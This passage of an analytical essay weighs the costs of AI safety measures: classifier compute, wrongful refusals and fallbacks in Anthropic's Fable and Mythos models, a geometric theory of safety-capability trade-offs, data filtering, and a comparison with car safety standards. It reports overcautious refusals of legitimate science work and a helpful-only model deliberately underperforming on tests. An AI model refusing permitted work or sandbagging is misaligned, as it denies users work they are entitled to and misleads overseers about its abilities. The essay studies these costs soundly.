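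The improvement is smaller than the usual summary suggests, because the paper's 40-fold saving in compute is relative to another new classifier, which reads the request and answer together. In a copy of the paper's results by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, that classifier uses 1.5 times as much compute as the previous generation. The final system uses 3.5% as much as the previous generation, which is about a 29-fold saving. This is also consistent with Anthropic's figure, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

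The same copy lists a refusal rate of 0.073% for the previous generation, far below the 0.38% in the first paper. If the lower figure is accurate, the new design reduced refusals by about a third, and the rest of the apparent fall came from earlier improvements or a different way of counting.

Refusals also depend heavily on what people ask. The first version wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, which are mostly at school and college level, and 26.05% of the doctoral-level ones in GPQA. At the average rate of 0.38%, someone who sends 40 ordinary requests a day would get about one extra refusal a week, while a chemist who sends 40 doctoral-level questions a day would get about ten a day. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so a developer can reduce wrongful refusals by spending more on compute.

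### Why rare harm makes false alarms common

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and a classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate requests. Out of every 10,000 requests, 9,999 are legitimate, and the classifier blocks

9,999 × 0.005 ≈ 50

of them. It therefore blocks about 50 legitimate requests for each harmful request it receives. Even if it catches every harmful request, only one block in 51 is correct. A classifier that is right 99.5% of the time about legitimate users is still wrong in 98% of its blocks.

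If h is the share of requests that are harmful and f is the share of legitimate requests that the classifier blocks, the classifier blocks f × (1 − h)/h legitimate requests for every harmful request it receives. The table shows this number for three rates, and the last two match the traffic figures for Anthropic's classifiers.

| Share of requests that are harmful | 0.5% wrongly blocked | 0.38% wrongly blocked | 0.05% wrongly blocked |
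|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 38 | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 380 | 50 |

Counting the whole 0.05% as mistakes slightly overstates the newer system's error rate, because some of the flagged requests were presumably harmful. But if one request in 10,000 is harmful, at most a fifth of the flags can be correct.

Whether 50 wrongful blocks are too many depends on what the classifier prevents. If each one wastes five minutes, users lose about four hours in total for each harmful request stopped. That loss is worth accepting to block a request for serious help with a biological weapon but not to block a request for a rude joke, which is a reason to use strict classifiers only for the worst harms.

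### When a weaker model answers

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners and Fable 5 for everyone else. Both had the same parameters, but Fable 5 added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. When a classifier fires, a weaker model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that release describes Fable 5 as scoring about the same as Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't fire, and about the same as the older Opus 4.8 where they do.

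How often safety measures trigger fallbacks or refusals depends on what is counted. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by outside companies in which Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

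On long tasks, even rare fallbacks affect most jobs. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from a compiled copy and its documentation, often over many steps. Classifiers sent under 1% of the steps to a weaker model, but 72% of the jobs had at least one such step. For example, if the classifiers fire at random on one step in 200, a job of 254 steps has a 1 − 0.995²⁵⁴ = 72% chance of at least one fallback.

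The measured penalty also depends on how fallbacks are scored. Suppose an unrestricted model scores 80%, and a classifier sends 8% of tasks to a weaker model, which gets 60% of them right. Counting the weaker model's answers gives 0.92 × 80 + 0.08 × 60 = 78.4%, a penalty of 1.6 points. Counting each fallback as a failure gives 73.6%, a penalty of 6.4 points. The first score is closer to what users experience if the weaker model takes over automatically, and the second if they only get an error message. Vals AI published Fable 5's scores both ways.

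Fable and Mythos have identical parameters, so the difference between their scores isolates the effect of the restrictions around the model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult engineering and science tasks, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The 5.1-point gap is about two standard errors, so it is probably real. It is 8% of Mythos's score, close to the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Mythos 5 also scored higher than Fable 5, at 45% to 42%. Fable 5.1 still beat Opus 5, which scored 52.3%, so customers who accepted the restrictions got a better model than Anthropic's next best.

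In cybersecurity the loss is much larger, and deliberate. The classifiers fired consistently in all of Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such work. Safeguards had already reduced the cyber performance of Opus 4.8. Anthropic found it somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests without safeguards, but only comparable when safeguards were on. The safeguards are partly meant to reduce cyber capability, so the reduction is a loss in the ordinary sense only when a legitimate user needs the capability. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1 still blocks some benign work, and that it blocks more defensive coding than Opus 5 does.

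### Biology

The hardest cases are in biology, where the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. It expected many false alarms but accepted the inconvenience to biology users so that everyone else could have the model sooner. It estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

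In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. Users asking about symptoms, lab results and coursework benefited most, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 shows what the restrictions withhold, and by that comparison the biologist using Fable 5 at launch had lost most of the model's new ability in their field. The effect of releasing early with restrictions is measured against the alternative, which was having only Opus for a few more months. Against that baseline, the biologist had lost almost nothing and gained a better model for other work.

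### The comparison developers don't publish

Mythos went through the same training as Fable, including safety training, and gives safe responses to about 95% of harmful requests. The gap between the two therefore excludes any effect of safety training on the model they share.

A model trained without restrictions, which developers call "helpful-only", would be a better baseline for that question. Anthropic used such a version of Mythos 5.1 in a test of political influence campaigns, but ran all the ordinary capability tests, in mathematics, coding and office work, on the finished model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that some developers had reported testing helpful-only models for dangerous abilities, while others mentioned no such tests. Those tests are meant to measure how much harm a model could do, not how much ordinary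 skill is lost to safety measures.

Developers very rarely publish a leading model's scores on ordinary benchmarks both with and without safety training. The closest example is OpenAI's 2023 comparison of GPT-4 before and after RLHF, but its baseline was a model with no assistant training. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether safety training lowers a current model's coding or mathematics scores by several points or not at all. They also can't tell whether a developer avoided the loss through better methods or made up for it with more training.

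Publishing the scores would help, but they would need careful interpretation. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes tests in which helpful-only models differed from the released ones in more than refusal. Most of those tested kept helping with harmful requests even when told to refuse them, although they could follow other instructions. The helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 also deliberately underperformed on tests far more often than the released version when instructions gave it a goal that rewarded underperformance. If a model like that scored lower on a benchmark, safety training would appear to have improved ability when it had only reduced deliberate underperformance. A cleaner baseline would be a model trained the same way as the released one, leaving out only the examples and rewards that teach refusal, but training one could be expensive for a leading model.

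### Do customers leave?

Even an exact measure of lost ability wouldn't show how much business a developer loses. The usual example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which was less widely adopted than its less restricted rivals, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Leike gives this example in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* but calls it only a correlation.

Other differences between the products could easily explain the result. Anyone could download Stable Diffusion in 2022 and run it on their own computer for free, and programmers could build it into other products. Midjourney had a distinctive visual style that many people liked. OpenAI kept a waiting list for DALL·E 2 until September of that year. DALL·E 2 might have come third even without its content limits.

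A company could measure the effect of the limits by offering the same product at the same price with two levels of restriction, assigning new customers to them at random, and counting how many stay at each level. Comparing Fable's customers with those of Mythos would not work, because Anthropic vets the people and organizations it admits to Mythos. The biology update of August 2026 offers a more natural test. If the restrictions had been driving biologists away, biologists' use of Fable should have risen more after the update than use by groups such as lawyers, whose requests the old classifier rarely blocked.

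### What benchmark studies miss

Studies of safety training in open models can't detect blocks by a separate classifier, because the classifier isn't part of the model they test. They also leave out the terms on which a company sells access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) lists safeguards alongside price and data retention as things customers had complained about. Keeping records of conversations helps a developer find misuse, but it may prevent a hospital or law firm with strict duties of confidentiality from using the service at all, however well the model scores on tests.

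Customers can't tell how much of a model's price pays for safety screening. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same price for both current models, $40 per million tokens of output, although Fable has the stronger safeguards. If $40 just covered the cost of running the model alone, classifiers that raised that cost by 1% would add 40 cents, and classifiers that raised it by 23.7% would add $9.48. Usage limits are also hard to interpret. Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, reported that Fable 5 returned that July with 50% usage limits and a new classifier that might cause false alarms. Safety measures could explain the limits, but so could a shortage of computing capacity.

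Users can also lose confidence in a model's answers. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard against helping rivals build leading AI models, and at first it gave users no sign when it intervened. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the safeguard triggered on only 0.03% of requests. The essay argues that worry about it did more damage than the safeguard did, because anyone who got an odd answer about machine learning could suspect sabotage. Anthropic soon made the safeguard visible and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff". In a statement quoted in the essay, it said that hidden safeguards can be narrower and cause very few false alarms, while visible ones take longer to get right because users can probe them. The hidden version may well have been better by the usual measure, the share of legitimate requests affected.

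Benchmark studies can leave out the models that refuse most. *GMP* (2026) tests how well models do content moderation, which means deciding which posts break a site's rules. This requires giving the models abusive posts, and some models wouldn't process them. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss 20B failed on more than 90% of the examples, usually by returning an empty response, though some of these responses may have had a technical cause. *GMP* leaves the models with these failures out of its main analysis and lists them in an appendix. That makes sense for comparing how accurately models judge posts, but a company choosing a moderation model from the main results wouldn't learn that some models hardly do the job at all.

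## Whether safety and capability conflict by nature or by training method

Low-rank training prevented most of the damage that short fixed refusals do to reasoning, so most of that loss came from the training method. Some loss might remain even under the best possible method, because a skill and a safety property could depend on the same internal mechanisms. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, uses geometry to work out how much of the loss is unavoidable.

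### Skills and safety as directions

For each token a language model processes, each layer passes a list of numbers, often several thousand, to the next. This list is the model's internal state at that layer. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, just as a list of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, and the geometry works the same way.

Young assumes that skills and safety properties correspond to directions in this space, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. The arithmetic direction is the one in which a tiny shift of fixed size raises the model's arithmetic score most. The safety direction is the one along which the model becomes safer. The assumption has the most support for simple properties. Young cites Arditi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses a request.

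Training shifts the state. RLHF normally includes a penalty for changing the probabilities of the model's answers too much, and Young turns this into a limit, B, on the length of the shift. Let δ be the shift, v the safety direction and c the capability direction, with v and c both scaled to length 1. The safety gain and the capability change are then

ΔS = v · δ and ΔC = c · δ

where the dot means the same as it did for gradients.

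Suppose arithmetic is the direction (1, 0), safety is the direction (0.5, 0.87), which is 60 degrees away, and the length of the push, B, is 1. Pushing straight towards safety raises safety by 1 and arithmetic by 0.5. A developer who requires arithmetic to stay the same can only push along (0, 1), which raises safety by 0.87.

Young's tax rate measures how much this insistence restricts the developer. It is the squared length of the safety direction's projection, or shadow, on the capability directions:

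τ = |P_C v|²

For a single capability at an angle α to safety, τ is cos²α. The largest safety gain that leaves capability unchanged is

B√(1 − τ)

At 80 degrees the tax rate is 0.03, and the developer can still get about 98% of the full safety gain. At 60 degrees the rate is 0.25 and the developer gets 87%. At 30 degrees the rate is 0.75 and the developer gets 50%.

If capability may change, the developer has more choices. A push of length B at an angle φ from the capability direction changes capability by B cos φ and safety by B cos(α − φ). Expanding the second cosine and substituting ΔC for B cos φ gives Young's frontier, the most safety obtainable for each change in capability:

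ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

With the directions 60 degrees apart and B equal to 1, the largest possible safety gain is 0.87 when capability doesn't change and 1 when capability changes by 0.5, as in the example. At 90 degrees, both goals still draw on the same limited push, although Young describes the trade-off as vanishing there. Using the push to gain 0.6 in capability leaves a safety gain of at most 0.8.

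A real model has many skills to protect, and their joint rate isn't always the sum of their separate rates. The rates do add up when the skills are at right angles to each other, so two such skills, each 60 degrees from safety, have a joint rate of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. When skills overlap, the joint rate can be less than the sum, as Young notes, but it can also be much more. For example, if safety is (0, 1) and the two skills are (1, 0) and (0.98, 0.17), the separate rates are 0 and 0.03, but the joint rate is 1 because no push towards safety leaves both skills unchanged. This may partly explain why Niu and colleagues got less safety when they protected more tasks.

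### The missing sign

Squaring the projection removes its sign, so the tax rate is the same whether safety and capability help or hurt each other. In the example with arithmetic at 60 degrees, they help each other. A developer who holds arithmetic fixed gives up 13% of the safety gain and the improvement in arithmetic that would have come with it, so "tax" is an odd name for this loss. If safety is (−0.5, 0.87) instead, the angle is 120 degrees and the two conflict. A full push towards safety then lowers arithmetic by 0.5, but the tax rate is still 0.25.

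The table gives safety gains and capability changes as percentages of B.

| Angle | Tax rate | Safety gain with capability held fixed | Capability change from a full push towards safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +100 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 50 | +87 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 87 | +50 |
| 80° | 0.03 | 98 | +17 |
| 90° | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 100° | 0.03 | 98 | −17 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 87 | −50 |
| 150° | 0.75 | 50 | −87 |
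| 180° | 1 | 0 | −100 |

At 0 degrees the frontier equation becomes ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together by the same amount. They conflict above 90 degrees, and the equation becomes ΔS = −ΔC, a unit of capability lost for each unit of safety gained, only at 180 degrees. This contradicts Young's description of the trade-off at 0 degrees as "linear and unavoidable" and of angles near 0 as the hard case, where any safety gain loses nearly as much capability.

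The mistake may come from using "safety direction" in two senses. Young defines it as measuring the "safety-relevant content" of the internal state, which could just mean the presence of a dangerous topic. A direction that detects dangerous chemistry may well lie close to the direction for skill at chemistry. The direction that makes the model safer would then be close to 180 degrees from the skill direction.

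The equations are sound, and one of Young's later results, on a "negative tax", has the correct sign. Reporting the cosine instead of its square would preserve the sign, which also matters in practice. Sun and colleagues' correction takes the sign into account by changing the safety gradient only where that gradient would harm reasoning, while a null-space method removes every overlap with the protected skills, including any that would have improved them.

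Steering experiments, in which researchers add a chosen direction to a model's internal state while it runs, provide some evidence about the signs of effects. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares 960 directions, each scaled to change the model's output probabilities by the same amount. Reversing the original direction reversed the measured effect.

The same data fit Young's straight-line formula less well. If an effect is proportional to the cosine, going from a cosine of 0.30 to 1 should add more than twice as much as going from 0 to 0.30. In *SteerCheck*, going from 0 to 0.30 added 44% of the full effect, and going from 0.30 to 1 added only 27%. The comparison pools three groups of directions that differ in other ways, and Young allows for correcting the angles when some shifts change the output more than others. Still, the poor fit is a reason not to treat 87% or 98% as a forecast for a real model.

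### Losses the angle doesn't require

A measured penalty can be much larger than the geometry requires. Suppose the directions for safety and arithmetic are at 90 degrees, and clumsy training produces a shift that raises safety by 0.8 and lowers arithmetic by 0.6. Removing the arithmetic part of the shift restores arithmetic without reducing safety. Something similar may have happened when Xie and colleagues' rewording restored most of s1.1-7B's reasoning. The remaining loss could be a real conflict or further damage from the method, and we can't tell which from a benchmark score alone.

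Young shows that this geometry can describe null-space methods, low-rank training and weight averaging. Young treats the earlier findings on these methods as consistent with the theory but not as evidence for it, because any theory with an adjustable parameter ranging from full conflict to full independence would also fit them.

In one case, the theory may not even fit the results. Young writes that it predicts Huang and colleagues' finding that reasoning suffers more than other abilities, because reasoning shares more machinery with safety. But that prediction requires a measured angle, which Young doesn't supply. And Huang and colleagues tested only reasoning, so their results can't show that other abilities suffered less.

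A real test would measure the angles before safety training and compare the predicted losses with the actual ones. Young hopes developers could eventually use such measurements to decide which skills to protect before paying for a training run. But the directions may change too quickly for this to work. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) describes a related method that uses small sets of examples, in areas such as reasoning and coding, to estimate which parameter changes matter to general ability. The method updates these estimates periodically because the directions can shift during training. Young accepts that the theory describes only small changes near the original model, so it may be of little use for predicting the effects of training that changes a model a great deal.

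The evidence so far doesn't establish that every method of making a model safer must reduce its capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, takes a similar view of the alignment tax and recommends that researchers measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that usefulness must fall.

### Would a larger model have less conflict?

Young's most useful prediction concerns model size. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so unrelated features can't all sit at right angles to one another. Some of the overlap between safety and a skill may exist only because the space is crowded. Other overlap may come from the data, because the skill and the safety property really do involve the same knowledge, and a bigger model won't remove it. Young writes this as

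τ = τ₀ + R(d)

where τ₀ is the permanent part and R(d) is the part due to crowding in a model whose internal state has d numbers. If m unrelated skills point in random directions, R(d) is about m/d. With 100 such skills it is 0.10 at 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 at 10,000. Add one skill whose permanent overlap with safety has a cosine of 0.5, and the total falls from about 0.35 to about 0.26 but never below 0.25. If the number of unrelated skills grows as fast as the number of dimensions, the crowding part doesn't shrink at all.

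A randomly placed skill is as likely to be less than 90 degrees from safety as more than 90, so crowding should improve about as many skills as it harms. Crowding could spread benchmark scores out, but it can't explain why most of them would fall. A consistent loss across many unrelated tasks would suggest a poor training method or a real conflict.

Young proposes plotting each task's penalty against model size. If the penalty keeps shrinking, the overlap was due to crowding and larger models will solve the problem. If it levels off above zero, the conflict is permanent. A fair test would need models trained the same way to the same level of safety, since a smaller penalty might otherwise only mean milder safety training. It would also need to show negative penalties instead of counting them as zero. Even then, a poor training method could leave a steady penalty at every size that looks just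 like a permanent conflict.

Nobody seems to have published such a test. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reviewed research on how the effort of alignment changes with model size and found no study that measured it directly. On whether the alignment tax shrinks with size, Canale relies mainly on two studies published years before Young's prediction. Canale's own experiments measured how much training a model needs to reach a fixed safety target, not how much ability it loses.

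### When the requirement is to remove a skill

Some safety requirements conflict with capability regardless of the model's geometry. Young gives the example of persuasion. Persuasive and manipulative writing both require a sense of what readers believe and which framing will move them. Similarly, knowing how to make a dangerous compound is largely a matter of knowing chemistry.

If a rule requires a model to be unable to do something, the loss of that skill is intended, and no training method can satisfy the rule while keeping the skill. The same knowledge may also serve defence. For example, a vaccine designer and an attacker could both want to know which mutations help a virus spread. Better training methods can reduce how much harmless related knowledge the model loses along with the skill.

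O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, measured this by filtering training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strong filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which excluded 8% to 10% of documents. Their weak filter worked the same way for most of training, but in the final stage it sent flagged documents to a classifier that could restore them. The table gives scores in percent. Guessing would score 25% on both the threat questions and MMLU.

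| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biological threats, choices not shown together | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

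The filters removed much of the targeted knowledge and hardly affected the rest. The strong filter's loss of 1.7 points on MMLU is probably real, since the test has about 14,000 questions and the drop is nearly three standard errors. But MMLU includes medical subjects, so some of the loss may reflect knowledge the filter was meant to remove. The weak filter's gain on Lambada is probably not a benefit of filtering, because that test is sensitive to format and extra training on multiple-choice questions raised the unfiltered model's score by almost 10 points. Filtering increased training computation by less than 1%.

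These scores don't count losses to some of the people most likely to be affected, such as hospital virologists. O'Brien and colleagues tested school and college biology separately, as harmless knowledge worth keeping, but they excluded virology and medical genetics from that test because those subjects overlap so much with the threat questions. The exclusion makes sense for judging whether the filter hit its target. However, the list of blocked terms included "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", and in one evaluation only 44% of the documents it flagged contained the targeted knowledge.

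### How much neighbouring knowledge goes too

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove a model's medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping its knowledge of biology. They filtered only medical words and phrases out of the training data, rather than whole documents. An unfiltered model could match the medical ability of their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with about one seven-thousandth of the training computation. When they discarded whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. On multiple-choice tests, filtering by words slightly lowered the biology score and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or on non-scientific subjects.

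No classifier separates two subjects perfectly. When Rathi and Radford filtered more aggressively, they removed more medicine but also lowered performance on everything else. Medicine and biology are also easier to tell apart than the defensive and offensive uses of the same fact. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, which has both kinds of use.

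*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer loss in related subjects. The researchers trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. Removing only the biology articles made the models worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Removing those articles as well reduced the models' knowledge of biology further, but also made them even worse at the related subjects. Under both filters, the models got slightly better at predicting articles on history, geography and culture, because the researchers spent the same computation on fewer subjects.

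One alternative to filtering reserves a small part of the network for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changes only that part, which the researchers set to zero when training ends. The model then knew less biology than either filtered model, and its loss in related subjects was between theirs. The method needs about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge. The models are tiny by current standards, and the scores measure how well they predict text, which may not match how well they would do useful work.

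Filtering training data can remove a skill other than the dangerous one. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of text, with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models predicted how mutations change a protein. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones.

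The filter seems to separate viruses cleanly from everything else, but it was much less well targeted among viruses. In the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects fell by 0.34 for the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.02 for the family that includes influenza. A filter intended to prevent a pandemic could therefore hinder HIV research more than work on a dangerous flu strain.

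The harm to viral predictions also grew with model size. On a plot like the one Young proposes, this would look like a permanent, worsening conflict, although here the loss is intended. Maiwald and colleagues didn't test Young's theory, since they changed what the models initially learned, while Young describes a limited change to a finished model.

### Removing knowledge or restricting who can use it

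Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, which is called unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful material. It suppressed answers to the threat questions about as well as filtering did, with similarly small effects on general ability. But further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly brought the answers back, which did not happen in the filtered models. Circuit breaking may have little effect on general ability partly because it removes little knowledge.

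A company that keeps control of its model can avoid some of the conflict by treating users differently, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. Shilov and colleagues note that their method produces two models from one training run, one with the reserved part and one without, so a company could give vetted researchers the first. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a database of the missing knowledge, because their filtered models could still use information placed in the prompt.

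Neither arrangement works for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't control who uses it. Training the model to refuse doesn't help much either when users can undo that training. The developer has to withhold the knowledge from virologists as well as attackers, and may not succeed for long. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest filtered model's performance on viral proteins by training it on the missing sequences, and the computing time cost at most $79.

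## What vehicle safety standards have cost since 1968

NHTSA has estimated how much safety equipment added to the cost of the average new car in every model year from 1968 to 2019. The full set of equipment became much more expensive over that time, even though most individual devices probably became cheaper to make.

### How NHTSA puts a price on a standard

NHTSA's contractors take cars apart and, where they can, compare the same model from before and after a standard took effect. For each piece, they estimate the materials, minutes of labor and machine time needed to make it. Together these give the variable cost, the cost of making one more unit. NHTSA multiplies this by 1.51 to estimate how much the equipment adds to the price of the car.

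The multiplier comes from carmakers' accounts. Variable costs are about 74% of their sales revenue, so the wholesale price is about 1.36 times the variable cost. Dealers add another 11%:

1.36 × 1.11 = 1.51

A device that costs $100 to make therefore adds an estimated $151 to a vehicle's price, averaged over everything a carmaker sells. Individual buyers may have paid more or less because, as Simons notes, carmakers charge what buyers in each part of the market will pay, recovering less than the full cost on cheap models and more on expensive ones.

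Simons counts only the cost of equipment beyond what every car and light truck (pickup, van or SUV) already had in 1965. Every vehicle had at least a one-speed windshield wiper by then, so only the extra $5.58 for a wiper with more speeds counts. A windshield washer adds $15.43, even for cars, because some light trucks didn't have one in 1965, although every car did. The cost of the windshield standard therefore starts at $21.01. All of Simons's amounts are in 2019 dollars.

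The early figures depend heavily on the baseline. The estimated cost for the average 1968 car was $251 in a 2017 edition of the same study and is $352 in the current edition, mainly because the current edition counts equipment that the older one treated as free.

Simons then separates the equipment attributable to a standard from what carmakers were already fitting when the government proposed the standard. Antilock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking in a hard stop, add $402 to the average 2019 car. Only $93 of that is attributable, because most cars had them before NHTSA proposed the standard that made them necessary. Front air bags add $365, all of it attributable, because no cars outside small test fleets had them when NHTSA made its proposal in 1983.

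This rule can overstate or understate the cost of a standard. It assumes that voluntary fitting would have stopped growing on the day of the proposal, which overstates the cost if more buyers would have wanted the device anyway. Peltzman made the same point about benefits when he argued that they often arrive without regulation, only more slowly. But some carmakers fit a device early because they expect a rule, and Simons counts that equipment as voluntary, which understates the cost.

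### The cost for an average car

| Model year | Cost of safety equipment | Attributable to standards | Added weight (lb) | Average price paid for a car | Cost as share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | $352 | $94 | 33.6 | | |
| 1970 | $449 | $170 | 55.5 | $18,360 | 2.4% |
| 1976 | $607 | $327 | 87.3 | | |
| 1980 | $570 | $308 | 79.3 | $20,130 | 2.8% |
| 1985 | $552 | $301 | 76.5 | | |
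| 1990 | $912 | $559 | 101.0 | $26,547 | 3.4% |
| 2000 | $1,632 | $927 | 160.0 | $30,284 | 5.4% |
| 2010 | $2,270 | $1,424 | 199.6 | $29,104 | 7.8% |
| 2019 | $2,428 | $1,604 | 238.9 | $26,385 | 9.2% |

(Simons gives average prices only for selected years.)

The cost fell between 1976 and 1985, when no major new standard for cars took effect. Existing equipment became cheaper, and smaller cars needed less of it. The cost rose steeply in the early 1990s, as carmakers fitted antilock brakes and front air bags. It rose steeply again after 2005 with side air bags, tire-pressure monitors and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Rear cameras followed in the 2010s.

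The rise in safety equipment's share of the average car's price after 2000, from 5.4% to 9.2%, overstates the growing burden on buyers, because the price itself fell by almost $4,000 over the same years. At the 2000 price, the equipment on a 2019 car would have been 8.0% of the price. The average price probably fell partly because people with more to spend moved to SUVs, which count as light trucks. On the average light truck of 2019, safety equipment cost $2,269, or 5.9% of the $38,207 price.

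When the two groups are weighted by sales, safety equipment made up 4.7% of the average price in 2002, the first year for which Simons has prices for both, and 6.6% in 2019. Standards account for only part of that share. For cars alone, the part attributable to standards rose from just under 1% of the price in 1970 to about 6% in 2019.

### Why a single device gets cheaper

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Engineers describe this with a learning curve, in which the cost per unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number made doubles. The progress rate is the fraction of the cost that remains after each doubling. At a rate of 0.93, a $100 device costs $93 after one doubling and $86.49 after two.

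If C₀ is the cost when manufacturers have made N₀ units, and p is the progress rate, the cost after N units is

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)^(ln p / ln 2)

For p = 0.93 the exponent is about −0.105. Simons works through the example of upper interior head protection, the energy-absorbing material around the roof and pillars of a car. Contractors priced it at $16.62 for 2001 models, when carmakers had sold about 18 million vehicles that had it. By 2019 they had sold 306 million, which is 17 times as many, or just over four doublings:

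$16.62 × 17^(−0.105) ≈ $12.35

Extending the curve back to 1999, when total sales were only 3 million, gives an estimated cost of $20.04 per vehicle. The estimated cost therefore fell by 38% in twenty years.

Most of the fall in cost came early, because a device gets cheaper very slowly once it is in every new vehicle. Cumulative sales doubled five times between 1999 and 2006, but the sixth doubling took until 2013, and at the 2019 rate of sales the seventh would have come in about 2024.

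The cost per average car can rise while carmakers are still introducing a device, because a growing share of cars have it. Only 21% of new cars had the head protection in 1999, so it added $4.11 to the cost of the average car. By 2003 every new car had it, and it added $15.03, even though each installation had become cheaper. The average then fell gradually to $12.35.

The total kept rising because NHTSA kept adding requirements. Tire-pressure monitors, rear cameras and stronger roofs add $381 to the average 2019 car, and hardly any car had them in 2000. NHTSA also tightened existing standards. The original roof-strength standard adds $4.46 and 2.9 lb to a 2019 car, while its later upgrade adds $103 and 35.4 lb. Protection against side impacts began with the $61 door beams. Carmakers then had to add stronger sides and padding to pass a crash test, at $145, and later added side air bags, at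 $274. The buyer of a 2019 car paid for all three, even if each had become cheaper since it was introduced.

### How much of the fall did anyone measure?

The $12.35 for head protection is a calculation. Contractors priced the equipment once, for models from around 2001, and Simons applied an assumed progress rate to every other year. NHTSA had usable cost estimates from different dates for only five technologies:

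| Technology | Progress rate |
|---|---|
| Antilock brakes | 0.87 |
| Adjustable head restraints | 0.91 |
| Driver air bags | 0.93 |
| Dual master brake cylinders | 0.95 |
| Lap and shoulder belts | 0.96 |

Simons uses the average, given as 0.93, for nearly everything else. The main exceptions are other belts and head restraints, which get the rates for their own type, and roof strength and fuel systems, which get 0.98 because engineers have to design them separately for each model.

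The fall in cost is well supported for antilock brakes. Estimates based on the two sets of teardowns put a rear-wheel system at about $795 in 1990 and $442 in 2005. But estimates for two dates aren't enough to determine why the cost fell. Carmakers may have learned from making more of the systems, or electronics may have become cheaper for everyone.

The choice of technologies also favors falling costs. NHTSA had estimates from two dates for energy-absorbing steering columns, and their cost rose slightly. Simons left them out because the design had changed dramatically in between. That is a fair reason, but buyers still have to pay for redesigned equipment. Simons also left out a rise in the cost of one type of rear lap belt because the result came from only a few models.

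Leaving out the steering columns makes little difference to the example. The five printed rates average 0.924, and adding a sixth technology whose cost didn't change would raise the average to 0.937. At that rate, the head protection would cost $12.74 in 2019 instead of $12.35. Using the wrong one of the five rates matters more, since the head protection would cost $9.41 at the rate for antilock brakes and $14.07 at the rate for seat belts.

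Simons tested the same uncertainty for the whole car:

| Progress rate assumed | Cost in 1970 | Cost in 2019 | Share of 2019 price |
|---|---|---|---|
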